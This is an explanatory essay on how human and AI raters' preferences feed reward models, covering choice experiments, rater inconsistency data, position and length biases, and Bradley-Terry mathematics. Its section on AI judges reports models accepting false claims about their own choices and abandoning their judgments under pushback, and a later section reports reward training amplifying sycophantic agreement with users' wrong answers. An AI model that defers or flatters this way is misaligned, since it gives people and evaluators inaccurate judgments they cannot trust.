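Economists are particularly interested in this question because they use people's choices to estimate their preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested it with money in *Does choice change preferences?* (2021). They recruited 840 people on Prolific and preregistered their design and main analysis.

One of their lotteries offered a 32% chance of £4.70 and paid £1.50 otherwise. Some participants first compared it with a lottery with the same prizes but only a 27% chance of the larger one, so they had good reason to choose the original. Others compared it with a version with a 37% chance, so they had good reason to reject it. Everyone then chose between the original lottery and a new one, which offered a 38% chance of £3.70 and paid £1.70 otherwise. Each participant went through eight such sets, and the researchers paid out one randomly selected choice.

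If choosing a lottery makes people like it more, those who had chosen the original lotteries should have favoured them in the later comparisons. Alós-Ferrer and Granic analysed 586 people, after excluding anyone who had taken an obviously worse lottery, and found almost no difference. On average, those who had chosen the original lotteries took them 6.05 times out of eight, those who had rejected them took them 6.02 times, and a third group, which had not seen them before, took them 6.06 times.

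In the four of the eight later comparisons that were difficult because the options were close in value, people took the original lottery about 60% of the time if they had chosen it before and 58% if they had rejected it. The difference was not statistically significant. The sample was slightly smaller than the target of 650 people, which was based on an effect half as large as the average that Enisman and colleagues report. The researchers could have missed a very small effect, but probably not one of average size.

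Higher stakes may explain the difference from the face experiments. A person who will be paid for a choice may think harder about what the options are worth and less about what they chose before. But in Chen and Risen's experiments, choosing seemed to have a larger effect when students were certain to receive the poster they chose. Their two comparisons were inconclusive, but they gave no sign that real consequences remove the effect.

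It may matter more that the lotteries were clearly defined. Each consisted of two prizes and a probability, which leaves little room to find new merits. A face has many features, so someone who believes they chose it can find something to like.

The first choices in the lottery experiment also differed from a pick between equals. Someone who takes a 32% chance of £4.70 over a 27% chance of the same amount gives up nothing and learns only that they prefer a better chance of winning money, so neither dissonance nor self-perception should change their preferences much. Alós-Ferrer and Granic accept that choices involving a trade-off might have a different effect. But they argue that psychologists had described an effect of choosing itself, which should have appeared in their experiment too. Their result is good evidence against that broad claim but much weaker evidence about arbitrary picks.

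AI rating resembles both kinds of experiment. Chatbot answers are open to interpretation, like faces, and raters usually gain nothing from liking the answer they picked. But detailed instructions make the options better defined. A rater checking two answers for factual errors has less room to reinterpret them than one judging which is more engaging.

### Values that move between choices

Choices can also depend on one another when nobody has manipulated them. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people first said how much they would pay, up to $3, for each of 60 snacks. Each person then made 210 choices, each between two of the snacks, and every snack appeared seven times.

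People chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. Zylberberg and colleagues found signs that people's preferences had changed, although researchers often attribute such inconsistency to random noise. Some pairs appeared twice, and people were less likely to repeat their choice when more trials separated the two appearances. The separation would make no difference if values stayed fixed and the noise was independent from trial to trial. However, part of this effect might come from people remembering and repeating their recent choices.

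The researchers then built a simple model in which each choice raises the value of the chosen snack and lowers that of the rejected one by the same amount. The best-fitting amount averaged 18 cents, and the adjusted values predicted choices better than the original prices. This improvement alone would not show that choosing changed anyone's preferences, because if the original prices were imprecise, each choice would also help to correct them, as in the poster example.

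Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that people construct a snack's value while deciding, and that their state of mind carries over to later decisions. Seeing French fries, for example, may make someone realise that they want something salty, and saltiness may then count for more in their next few choices. On this account, the thinking behind one choice affects later choices, even if the click itself changes nothing.

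### When an early pick becomes a rule

Raters rarely see the same chatbot answer twice, so coming to like a feature of an answer matters much more than coming to like the answer itself. Suppose a rater sees two equally good answers, one with bullet points and one in plain paragraphs, and happens to pick the one with bullet points. Asked for a reason, the rater writes that it is better organised. The first choice was arbitrary, but in the next close pair the rater may look for good organisation and choose the bullet points for that reason.

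The experiments make each part of this account plausible, but none shows all of it. In the face studies, people came to like the specific faces they thought they had chosen, but the researchers did not test whether they also came to like similar faces. The snack study is closer, since a craving for salt would affect many snacks, but the participants had real tastes and did not start from arbitrary picks. Raters may also do the opposite and vary their choices, like the listeners who switched between identical tones more often than chance would predict.

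If early picks do become rules, the data will contain less information than it seems to. Suppose 40 raters each judge 300 tied pairs in which one answer has bullet points and the other does not. If they pick at random every time, the 12,000 picks will split almost evenly, with a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. If each rater's first pick decides the other 299, there are in effect only 40 independent picks, and the standard error is

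$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{40}} \approx 0.08$$

or about 8 percentage points. A split of 58% to 42% in favour of bullet points would then be unremarkable, although the raters as a group had no preference at the start. Giving each rater more pairs would not help. Hiring more raters would, because their first picks would tend to balance out, unless most of them started with the same tie-breaking cue.

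No published experiment seems to have tested this in AI rating work. Researchers could test it using the position effect. In the first few tied pairs, they would put the answer with bullet points on the favoured side of the screen for half of the raters, and the plain answer there for the other half. All raters would then judge the same new pairs, with the sides randomised. If the first group chose bullet points more often than the second, its early arbitrary picks would probably have become a preference.

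## Signs of absent preferences in real AI feedback data

If raters often answer without holding a preference, the same person's ratings of the same thing should vary in existing datasets. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this variation in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, participants used a slider to score chatbot answers from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100.

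Neither dataset contains forced choices. A PRISM rater who likes two answers equally can put both sliders in about the same place, and PluriHarms raters do not compare answers at all. Scores can also shift without changing which answer a rater would choose. Someone in a bad mood might score every answer 20 points lower and still rank them in the same order.

### Similar questions, different scores

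Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

These figures depend heavily on which pairs count as similar. The researchers found a rate of 55% when they used a much wider pool of PRISM pairs. They also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9% unless a few raters contributed most of the consistent pairs.

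The PluriHarms figure for inconsistent ratings includes many score differences that make sense. All 673 cases come from seven pairs of requests, and the researchers expected different scores for four of those pairs. For example, one request is about how a school records grades, and its partner is more broadly about which personal details the school keeps. A later analysis by the researchers counts 106 cases as consistent because the rater scored the worse request more than 15 points higher. Those 106 cases are also among the 240 inconsistent ones under the definition in their appendix. Removing them leaves 134 inconsistent cases, or 20% of the 673.

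The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged that the requests in each pair differed only in wording. In 16.7% of these 281 cases, the scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But raters also scored the first version higher on average (80 versus 65), perhaps because it mentioned ignoring alarms, so the two may not have been equivalent.

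A pair about finding security flaws in an app is more convincing. The two wordings had almost the same average score (48 and 49), so neither seemed more harmful overall, yet 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. These raters disagreed about which wording was more harmful, so their differences cancelled out in the averages.

### The greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues kept the 44 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs in which one person had scored an identical answer, to the same prompt and from the same model, more than once. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average difference of 35. The researchers sorted the cases into four types.

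| Type | What the scores reflect | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot, from whatever stood out at the time | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
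| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with the user's political opinion, scored 63 and 85 |

They recommend that developers drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, fix whatever causes artifacts, and train on genuine preferences.

The researchers classified cases by judgment, calling a case a non-attitude when they could not think of any preference that would explain the scores. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk ended up in that group. They present this pattern as support for their categories, but they also considered the type of content when classifying, so their method partly produced the pattern. They accept that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently, and that a very unstable constructed preference can look just like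 a non-attitude.

The 44 cases also cannot show how often raters lack a preference, because they leave out anyone who scored the same greeting 80 and then 82. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports a less selective set. PRISM sent each opening prompt to up to four models at once, and sometimes two or more returned identical text. The paper includes all 44 cases where this happened (a different 44), however far apart the scores were. The median difference between one person's scores for identical text was 1 point, and the mean was 5.8. One participant scored three identical greetings 97, 93 and 97.

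These people could see the matching answers on one screen, which made it easy to be consistent. But some of the 44 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues classified may also come from a single screen. After the opening turn, PRISM participants rate two answers from the same model, and these can also be identical. In one published example, the reply refers back to the user's questions about investing, and the same person scored it 100 and 50. This person is unlikely to have received that reply, word for word, in two separate conversations.

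Four of the nine published PRISM examples include a score of exactly 50. Some raters may have scored one copy of the answer and left the other slider near the middle. The difference between the two scores would then be a measurement artifact, and the rater might have had a stable opinion of the answer.

### Do inconsistent raters change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent PluriHarms raters reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

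For this analysis they measured inconsistency in another way. Three AI models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater and theme, the researchers then calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores within a theme are about as scattered as their scores for unrelated prompts. The researchers treat a lower ratio as a sign of a more stable view. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than the rest. The correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65.

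The researchers then simulated panels of five raters, with 50 as the dividing line between harmless and harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of consistent raters reached a different majority verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11. It is unclear how these counts produce 18.6%, but their sum, 28, is close to 18.6% of 150 prompts. If the figure was calculated this way, removing the inconsistent raters changed the verdict on only 17 prompts, or about 11%.

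Removing any group of raters would flip some verdicts, because a small change in the panel can change the verdict on any prompt with scores near 50. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report results for panels drawn from a random half of the raters, which would be the natural comparison.

A larger problem is that the ratio does not test whether people give the same answer twice. A theme contains both mild and serious requests, which a careful rater should score differently. Someone who gives 90 to every request about privacy will look more consistent than someone who separates harmless requests from dangerous ones.

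The scale's upper limit can also make strict raters look consistent. Suppose one rater gives five serious requests 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and five milder ones 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. A stricter rater adds 30 points to every score but cannot go above 100, so the serious requests get 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100. Neither rater changed standards between requests, yet the ratio for the serious theme is 0.27 for the first rater and 0.04 for the strict one.

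For the milder theme, the strict rater's ratio is higher (0.48 against 0.27) because its denominator is smaller and the scores have not reached the top of the scale. The net effect therefore depends on how many themes score near the top. Several PluriHarms requests had average scores around 80 or above, so part of the link between consistency and severity could come from the scale itself.

The flipped verdicts show that a panel's decision depends on who is on it, but they are much weaker evidence that the removed raters had no real opinion. The ratio varied more between themes than between raters, and age, politics and other personal traits barely predicted it. Removing raters may therefore be the wrong remedy for a problem that comes mostly from particular themes.

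### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to several objections, including that better statistical models could account for the inconsistency, for example by estimating a separate error rate for each rater. They agree that such models exist but argue that the four types need different treatment. A model with more noise parameters would still count a score from someone with no opinion as weak evidence of an opinion. They add that the inconsistency leans towards leniency, which ordinary noise would not do. This second argument is weaker than the first, since the lean may be partly an effect of the scale.

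The researchers argue that the inconsistencies are not simply due to inattention, because they remain among raters who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. This rules out raters who ignore the task altogether. But a rater could pass the checks and still hurry through a dull greeting, and the researchers found the clearest non-attitudes in greetings.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that averaging over many ratings cancels only random errors, not shared tie-breaking habits like those described earlier. They also argue that checks need not cost too much, because even a small set of repeated items would help. They expect human judgments to remain important for safety, personalization and evaluation even if AI training comes to rely less on human feedback.

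They concede most to the objection that the problem may be too rare or too small to matter. They say it is not yet known how common the problem is, how much it affects trained models, or whether using their measures to filter raters would improve a reward model.

### Disagreement is not indifference

Most datasets never show the same pair to the same person twice, so researchers often rely on agreement between people. Wu cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the raters who labelled HH-RLHF, where guessing would give 50%. At least three quite different groups of raters could produce that figure, so it is not enough to conclude that many of the HH-RLHF raters had no preference.

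| What the raters are like | How often a rater repeats their own choice | How many raters would split on one pair |
|---|---|---|
| All prefer the same answer, but each clicks the wrong one a quarter of the time | About 63% | 75 to 25 on every pair |
| All agree on 26% of pairs and pick at random on the rest | 63% | Unanimous on some pairs, evenly on the others |
| All have firm preferences, but on each pair a quarter of people prefer the other answer | 100% | 75 to 25 on every pair |

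Only the second group contains indifferent people. Dropping the pairs on which raters disagree would remove ties in that group, but in the third it would remove the views of people with clear preferences. Agreement between raters cannot distinguish the three groups, and each of the other two measures distinguishes only some of them. A repeated choice does not always show a preference, because a rater who breaks every tie the same way will also repeat their choices.

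People can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another supportive, and a third practical, and each can be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a company should then clarify the question, whereas a real difference in values might justify giving people different chatbots.

PRISM contains some direct evidence of how much individually consistent raters can differ from each other. Kirk and colleagues found 40 cases in which two or more people scored the same answer to the same prompt. The highest and lowest scores differed by 35 points on average, compared with about 6 points when one person scored identical answers. Eight people scored the same reply to "hello", and their scores ranged from 21 to 100. Some of this spread must come from people using the slider differently, which would not affect their choices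 between two answers.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that raters' preferences between answers diverged in more than 30% of examples, and that systematic factors rather than random noise explained the divergence. If that is right, many of the pairs that look like ties in a dataset are pairs on which people hold opposite views.

### What a draw means

In public model contests such as Chatbot Arena, visitors can vote that neither answer wins. The site updates each model's rating after every vote, much as in chess, and a draw moves the two models' ratings closer together.

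Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned this last step in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. Using about 160,000 votes from three contests, 30–40% of them draws, they predicted each result from the ratings at that point. When they stopped updating the ratings after draws, predictions improved by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system. In one contest, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Ignoring the same number of votes at random made no difference, so the gain did not come from using fewer votes.

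Next, they had the AI model GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the questions for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Draws were more likely on the easiest questions (risk ratio 1.37) and the most objective ones (risk ratio 1.35). If 35% of votes are normally draws, a risk ratio of 1.37 means about 48% are draws on the easiest questions. The most subjective questions produced fewer draws, and most other levels showed no clear difference.

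Tang and colleagues suggest that any model can answer a very easy question, and that when a question has one right answer, both models will give it. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on how often they drew. Only the most mismatched tenth of pairs had fewer draws, with risk ratios of 0.89 to 0.96.

This last result seems to conflict with *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, which reported nearly twice as many ties between closely matched models as between typical ones. That analysis also found far fewer ties overall, so the two studies may count ties differently. Contest data can include both ordinary ties and votes that both answers are bad, and Kirk and colleagues merged these categories when they compared PRISM with such data. A voter who rejects both answers may still think one is worse.

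A draw can be informative about two answers even when it is nearly useless for ranking the chatbots that wrote them. If both chatbots correctly name the capital of France, the visitor has learned nothing about which one is better, but the answers are about equally good. A reward model scores answers, so it could use that information.

The draws also suggest that people are indifferent most often when both answers are right, and less often when a question calls for taste. If a company made these visitors choose, forced choices would therefore probably do the most harm on its simplest questions, where many of the verdicts would be arbitrary.

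### AI judges and the order of the options

Companies increasingly use AI models in place of human raters. An AI rater does not get tired or worry about looking ignorant, but it still has to judge close pairs.

In *Fragile preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026) had AI models choose between invented job applicants and between paint colours for a child's room. They tested three models on applicants and nine on colours, and grouped the options into four levels of quality. The models tended to choose the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, but they switched at different levels. With colours, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first option at the top two levels, and Claude 3 Haiku only at the top level. The researchers know of no similar pattern in people.

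They also used the models' temperature setting, which controls how random the output is, to test whether order only broke ties or overrode a preference. Suppose a model values colour A at 5 and colour B at 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the first colour, as it would if it valued the two equally. If a higher temperature adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first colour's value, the model will choose B 87.5% of the time when B comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, B wins 62.5% of the time, which reveals the preference for B.

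In the real test, eight of 12 colour pairs showed a statistically significant preference of this kind, although the choice had depended on order at a temperature of zero. Yin and colleagues conclude that order can make a model choose its less preferred option. But they note that preferences close to 50% are weak and that overriding them does little harm. They had picked pairs for which swapping the order changed the model's choice, so the results do not show how often order decides between two ordinary options.

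Position effects persisted when the researchers added a "tie" option. Asking in both orders and taking the majority verdict also fails because each option gets one vote, but a company could still record such a pair as undecided.

Even the models' underlying preferences depended on how the researchers asked. GPT-4o-mini chose Frosted Cyan over Transparent Ice Blue in English, made the opposite choice in Hebrew, and in Mandarin took whichever colour came first.

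### Telling an AI judge that it chose the other answer

Wu gave fifteen AI models a version of the choice-blindness test. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and explained its choices. Wu then replied as if the model had chosen the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger.

Nine of the models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. These rates are far below the 91% of swaps that people missed, but the models had an advantage because their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had them state only their choice, without reasons, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught almost every false claim.

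In another condition, Wu correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, but said the other was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Among the 13 models with valid data, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. These models could evidently identify their original choice but abandoned it anyway, which shows deference rather than blindness. Some models may have accepted the false claims for the same reason.

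Wu also reports that models were more likely to accept a false claim when their preference was weak. But Wu counted a preference as weak if it differed from the dataset's human label, without measuring its strength. Wu's human participants often disagreed with those labels too, so a model's preference could differ from the label and still be clear.

An AI judge normally sees each pair once, in a fresh conversation, and nobody misreports its choice. Answer order is a more practical concern, because every comparison has to present the answers in some order. If a judge always picks the first of two good answers, its verdicts on those pairs are noise when the company shuffles the order, but they favor the newest model when the company always lists that model's answers first.

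## How forced answers turn into reward: the mathematics

To train a reward model, a company repeatedly adjusts it to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the recorded clicks. The usual loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Here $m$ is the reward margin, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and $\sigma(m)$ is the Bradley-Terry probability of the rater's choice. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3.

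The gradient, which is the slope of the loss, determines how hard a click pushes on the margin:

$$\frac{dL}{dm} = -(1-\sigma(m))$$

Training moves the margin against this slope, so every click shifts the margin towards the chosen answer. The size of the slope is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen answer already leads by 3, and 0.95 when it trails by 3. It depends only on the current scores, so a click made without a preference has the same effect as one made with certainty.

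Now suppose that many raters compare the same two answers, that a share $p$ of them choose A, and that $m$ is A's score minus B's. The average gradient is $\sigma(m) - p$. Training stops moving the margin when this is zero, which happens at

$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Statisticians call this quantity the log-odds of choosing A. The margin on a tied pair therefore depends on how raters break the tie.

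### Raters who flip a coin

If raters choose at random on a tied pair, $p$ is 0.5 and the margin settles at zero, which is correct. Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores A one point above B. A click for A pushes the margin up by 0.27, and a click for B pushes it down by 0.73. On average, each click moves the margin 0.23 back towards zero.

Recording a tie as half a vote for each answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, has the same average effect on the reward model without the randomness of forced choices. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from Cohere, describes a similar method, in which the developers gave their most trusted tied pairs a target probability of 0.5.

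Random clicks make the estimates less precise. With 100 random clicks on one pair, the share choosing A has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the fitted reward margin has a standard error of about 0.2. With only one click, the share is either 0% or 100%, so the fitted margin has no finite value.

### One click per pair

After a single click, the observed share choosing A is either 0% or 100%, and the best-fitting margin is infinite. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) illustrate the danger in *Iterative Data Smoothing* with three options whose true values are 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. That one comparison has a 27% chance of favouring the third option. If it does, a reward model that fits the data perfectly places the third option infinitely far above the first, and a system trained to maximise the reward will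 choose the third.

Statisticians have known the general condition for the scores to all be finite since 1957. As Butler and Whelan (2000) explain in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, however the options are divided into two groups, each group must have won at least one comparison against the other. Two answers that raters compare only with each other, and only once, always fail this condition. Such pairs are normal in AI training. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a typical dataset has only half as many comparisons as answers.

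Reward models still work because they calculate scores from features that many answers share, rather than learning a separate score for each answer. If raters choose at random on thousands of pairs like the two basil answers, no shared feature predicts their choices, so the model cannot fit them with a general rule.

A large network can still fit random choices by memorising the pairs. For example, it might raise an answer's score because of an unusual phrase found only in that answer. Memorising is easier when the network is larger, few pairs resemble each other, and training repeats the same data. Command A's developers found that their reward models' performance collapsed on a second pass through the data. Zhu and colleagues note that the InstructGPT team had also seen reward models get worse on new data after one pass. Many passes over one-click pairs are therefore risky even if the raters'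 choices were perfectly random.

However, reward models may memorise clear preferences more than coin flips. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a reward model on 25 different subsets of the same data and compared its predictions for each pair with and without that pair in the training data. Memorisation was strongest for pairs whose answers people had scored far apart. The researchers suggest that the model reduces its loss by widening the margin on pairs it already ranks correctly. For PRISM, one of the two datasets, their training method used the gap between people's scores directly, which may have contributed to the result. They also excluded ties, so the study shows only that close pairs were memorised less than clear ones.

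### Raters who favour the first answer

Suppose a rater picks the first answer in 70% of tied pairs. If the company shuffles the order, A comes first half of the time and wins

$$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.5$$

of the comparisons. For the reward model, this rater is as harmless as a coin flipper.

Shuffling prevents a habit of choosing by position from favouring either answer, but if position influences clear choices too, shuffling also makes the true difference between the answers look smaller. Butler and Whelan describe an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that adds a fixed advantage for the first option, similar to home advantage in sport. Suppose this advantage adds 1 to the log-odds, and A is truly better by a margin of 1. A then wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 69%, which gives a margin of 0.80 instead of 1.

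If the order of answers isn't shuffled, raters' habit of picking the first one can favour one source. If a company always shows its newest model's answers first, those answers win 70% of the tied pairs and gain a reward margin of 0.85. If they come first in only 80% of tied pairs, they still win 62% of them and gain a margin of 0.49.

A typical reward model scores each answer separately, without information about which came first, so it can link the extra wins only to something in the text, such as the newest model's style. Reward models seem able to detect such styles. In PRISM, which contains answers from 21 AI models, Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models strongly favoured the output of particular AI models. Those preferences broadly matched people's own, so they need not have come from the order of the answers.

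A company that recorded which answer came first could estimate the first answer's advantage and remove it. The order has to vary, because if the newest model's answer always comes first, the company cannot separate the effect of its quality from the effect of its position. The standard correction also assumes that the advantage is the same in every pair, but a rater who uses position only to break ties gives the first answer no advantage in other pairs.

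### Raters who favour the longer answer

Shuffling the order of the answers does not cancel a preference for the longer one, and the experiments on balanced options suggest that raters might share a tie-breaking cue like this.

Suppose that 30% of pairs are tied and the longer answer wins 70% of them. In the other 70% of pairs, length has nothing to do with quality, and the longer answer wins half of the time. Overall, it wins

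$$0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.56$$

or 56% of comparisons. If the reward model knew only which answer was longer, it would learn a length bonus of

$$\log\frac{0.56}{0.44} \approx 0.24$$

On the tied pairs alone, the bonus would be $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. A reward model that could recognise tied pairs might learn to apply this larger bonus to them.

Real reward models also respond to quality, which can increase the length bonus. Suppose the better answer wins 90% of the untied pairs regardless of length, and the model adds one bonus for quality and another for length. The best-fitting length bonus is then about 0.45. In pairs where one answer is clearly better, length barely changes the predicted result, so these pairs do less to keep the bonus small. For this example, 0.24 is therefore closer to a minimum than to a typical value.

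More ratings would only make the reward model's estimate of the length bonus more precise. The bonus also carries over to new answers, because every answer has a length, whereas a phrase memorised from one pair may never appear again. Verhoeven and colleagues found this pattern in their reward models, which memorised training pairs in which the shorter or simpler answer had won but relied more on length when scoring unfamiliar pairs.

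In a reward model, a few strong preferences for shorter answers can outweigh many slight preferences for longer ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how reward models come to favour answers that agree with the user, but their theorems also apply to other features, such as length. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the average reward for a feature depends on the average log-odds across pairs in which only one answer has it. Suppose raters choose the long answer over the short one 56% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because it rambles. The nine pairs add 2.17 to the total log-odds and the tenth subtracts 2.94, so the average reward favours short answers.

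### From a small bonus to the longest answer

Companies can use a reward model to choose among several answers, a method called best-of-N. Suppose a chatbot writes 16 equally good answers about the basil plant, and the reward model gives each the same score for quality plus a bonus that rises with length. The longest answer scores highest, so the company shows it to the user, whether the bonus is 0.01 or 0.85. The raters favoured the longer answer in 56% of comparisons, but best-of-N selects the longest one every time.

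In practice, answers differ in quality, and the reward model makes other errors that dilute the effect. *PIKA* (2025) tested a reward model on 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The longest answer got the top score for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance, and the correlation between length and reward was 0.31. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found similar correlations, from 0.27 to 0.37, for three open reward models with eight billion parameters each. Some of this correlation may be justified, since longer answers can be more complete.

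Reinforcement learning favours high-scoring answers more gradually, because of the penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the ideal case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ by a factor that depends on its reward:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

The number $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the starting model writes equal numbers of short and long answers of the same quality, and the long ones score 0.24 higher. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model writes long answers 56% of the time, as often as raters chose them. With $\beta = 10$, the share rises to 92%. Training can greatly amplify a slight preference, but long answers can stay rare if the starting model almost never writes them.

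Shapira and colleagues tested their account on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For 30–40% of these prompts, public reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user than to answers that corrected the mistake. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set increased agreement with the user on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

Raters sometimes prefer longer answers for good reasons, so removing length from the reward is an imperfect remedy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both also made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts for which people preferred the longer response. To avoid this, a company would need to know which wins for longer answers came from tied pairs, but forced-choice data does not record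 ties.

### Why random mistakes keep the order

Random mistakes affect clear preferences too. Suppose a rater prefers A with probability $p$, but each click has a probability $s$ of being recorded the wrong way round. A's recorded wins consist of correctly recorded choices of A and wrongly recorded choices of B:

$$p' = (1-s)p + s(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2s)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $s = 0.2$, A's share falls from 90% to 74%, and its log-odds fall by more than half, from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still leads. As long as fewer than half of the clicks are wrong, every uneven preference moves closer to an even split without crossing it, and a pair already evenly split does not move.

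This formula also covers raters who sometimes guess. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those answers will be wrong, so the flip rate is 5%.

The mistakes shrink the log-odds of clear preferences the most. At a flip rate of 20%, a 60% preference keeps 59% of its log-odds, a 90% preference keeps 48%, and a 99% preference keeps 29%. No margin can exceed 1.39 at that flip rate, however bad the worse answer is.

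The compression does no harm if a company only wants to pick the best answer. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model then needs only to rank answers correctly, so any change that preserves their order is acceptable. During reinforcement learning, however, smaller margins keep the chatbot closer to its starting behaviour. A company could compensate by reducing the penalty for departing from that behaviour, but this would also amplify any length bonus.

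Random mistakes also mean a company needs more data. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. They prove an upper limit on the chatbot's error that is proportional to $1/(1-2s)$, where $s$ is the flip rate, and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. At a flip rate of 20%, a company would need about 2.8 times as many comparisons to get the same guarantee as with no flips.

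They also derive a loss that corrects for the flips on average:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-s)\,L(\text{recorded click}) - s\,L(\text{opposite click})}{1-2s}$$

At a flip rate of 20%, this method counts the loss for the recorded click 1.33 times and subtracts 0.33 times the loss for the opposite click. Chowdhury and colleagues say it also works for reward models. The company has to know or estimate the flip rate, and the mistakes have to be random.

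If raters' mistakes depend on the answers, they can reverse which answer appears to be preferred. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the shorter answer, but 30% of these raters click on the longer one by mistake, while nobody makes the opposite mistake. The shorter answer then wins only 42% of the time. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) calls learning from such item-dependent noise an open and critical challenge. It estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. If all of that noise were random flipping, a 90% preference would appear in the data as 59%, so the preferred answer would still win. If much of the noise depended on length or some other shared cue, the other answer might win instead.

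### Giving ties their own probability

The two older extensions of the Bradley-Terry model that Chen and colleagues used both give ties their own probability, but in different ways.

P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper, who published the Rao-Kupper model in 1967, assumed that judges notice a difference only when it exceeds some threshold. In their model, the probability that A wins is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B}}$$

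The probability that B wins has the same form with A and B exchanged, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The threshold is $\log\theta$, so a larger $\theta$ produces more ties. With $\theta = 1$, there are no ties and the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

Davidson (1970) wanted ties to leave the ratio of A's wins to B's wins unchanged. In Davidson's model,

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+2\nu\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+2\nu\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}}$$

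where a larger $\nu$ produces more ties. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that Davidson's model has two separate parts, one for whether there is a winner and one for which answer wins. The second part is ordinary Bradley-Terry. The Rao-Kupper model does not separate in this way.

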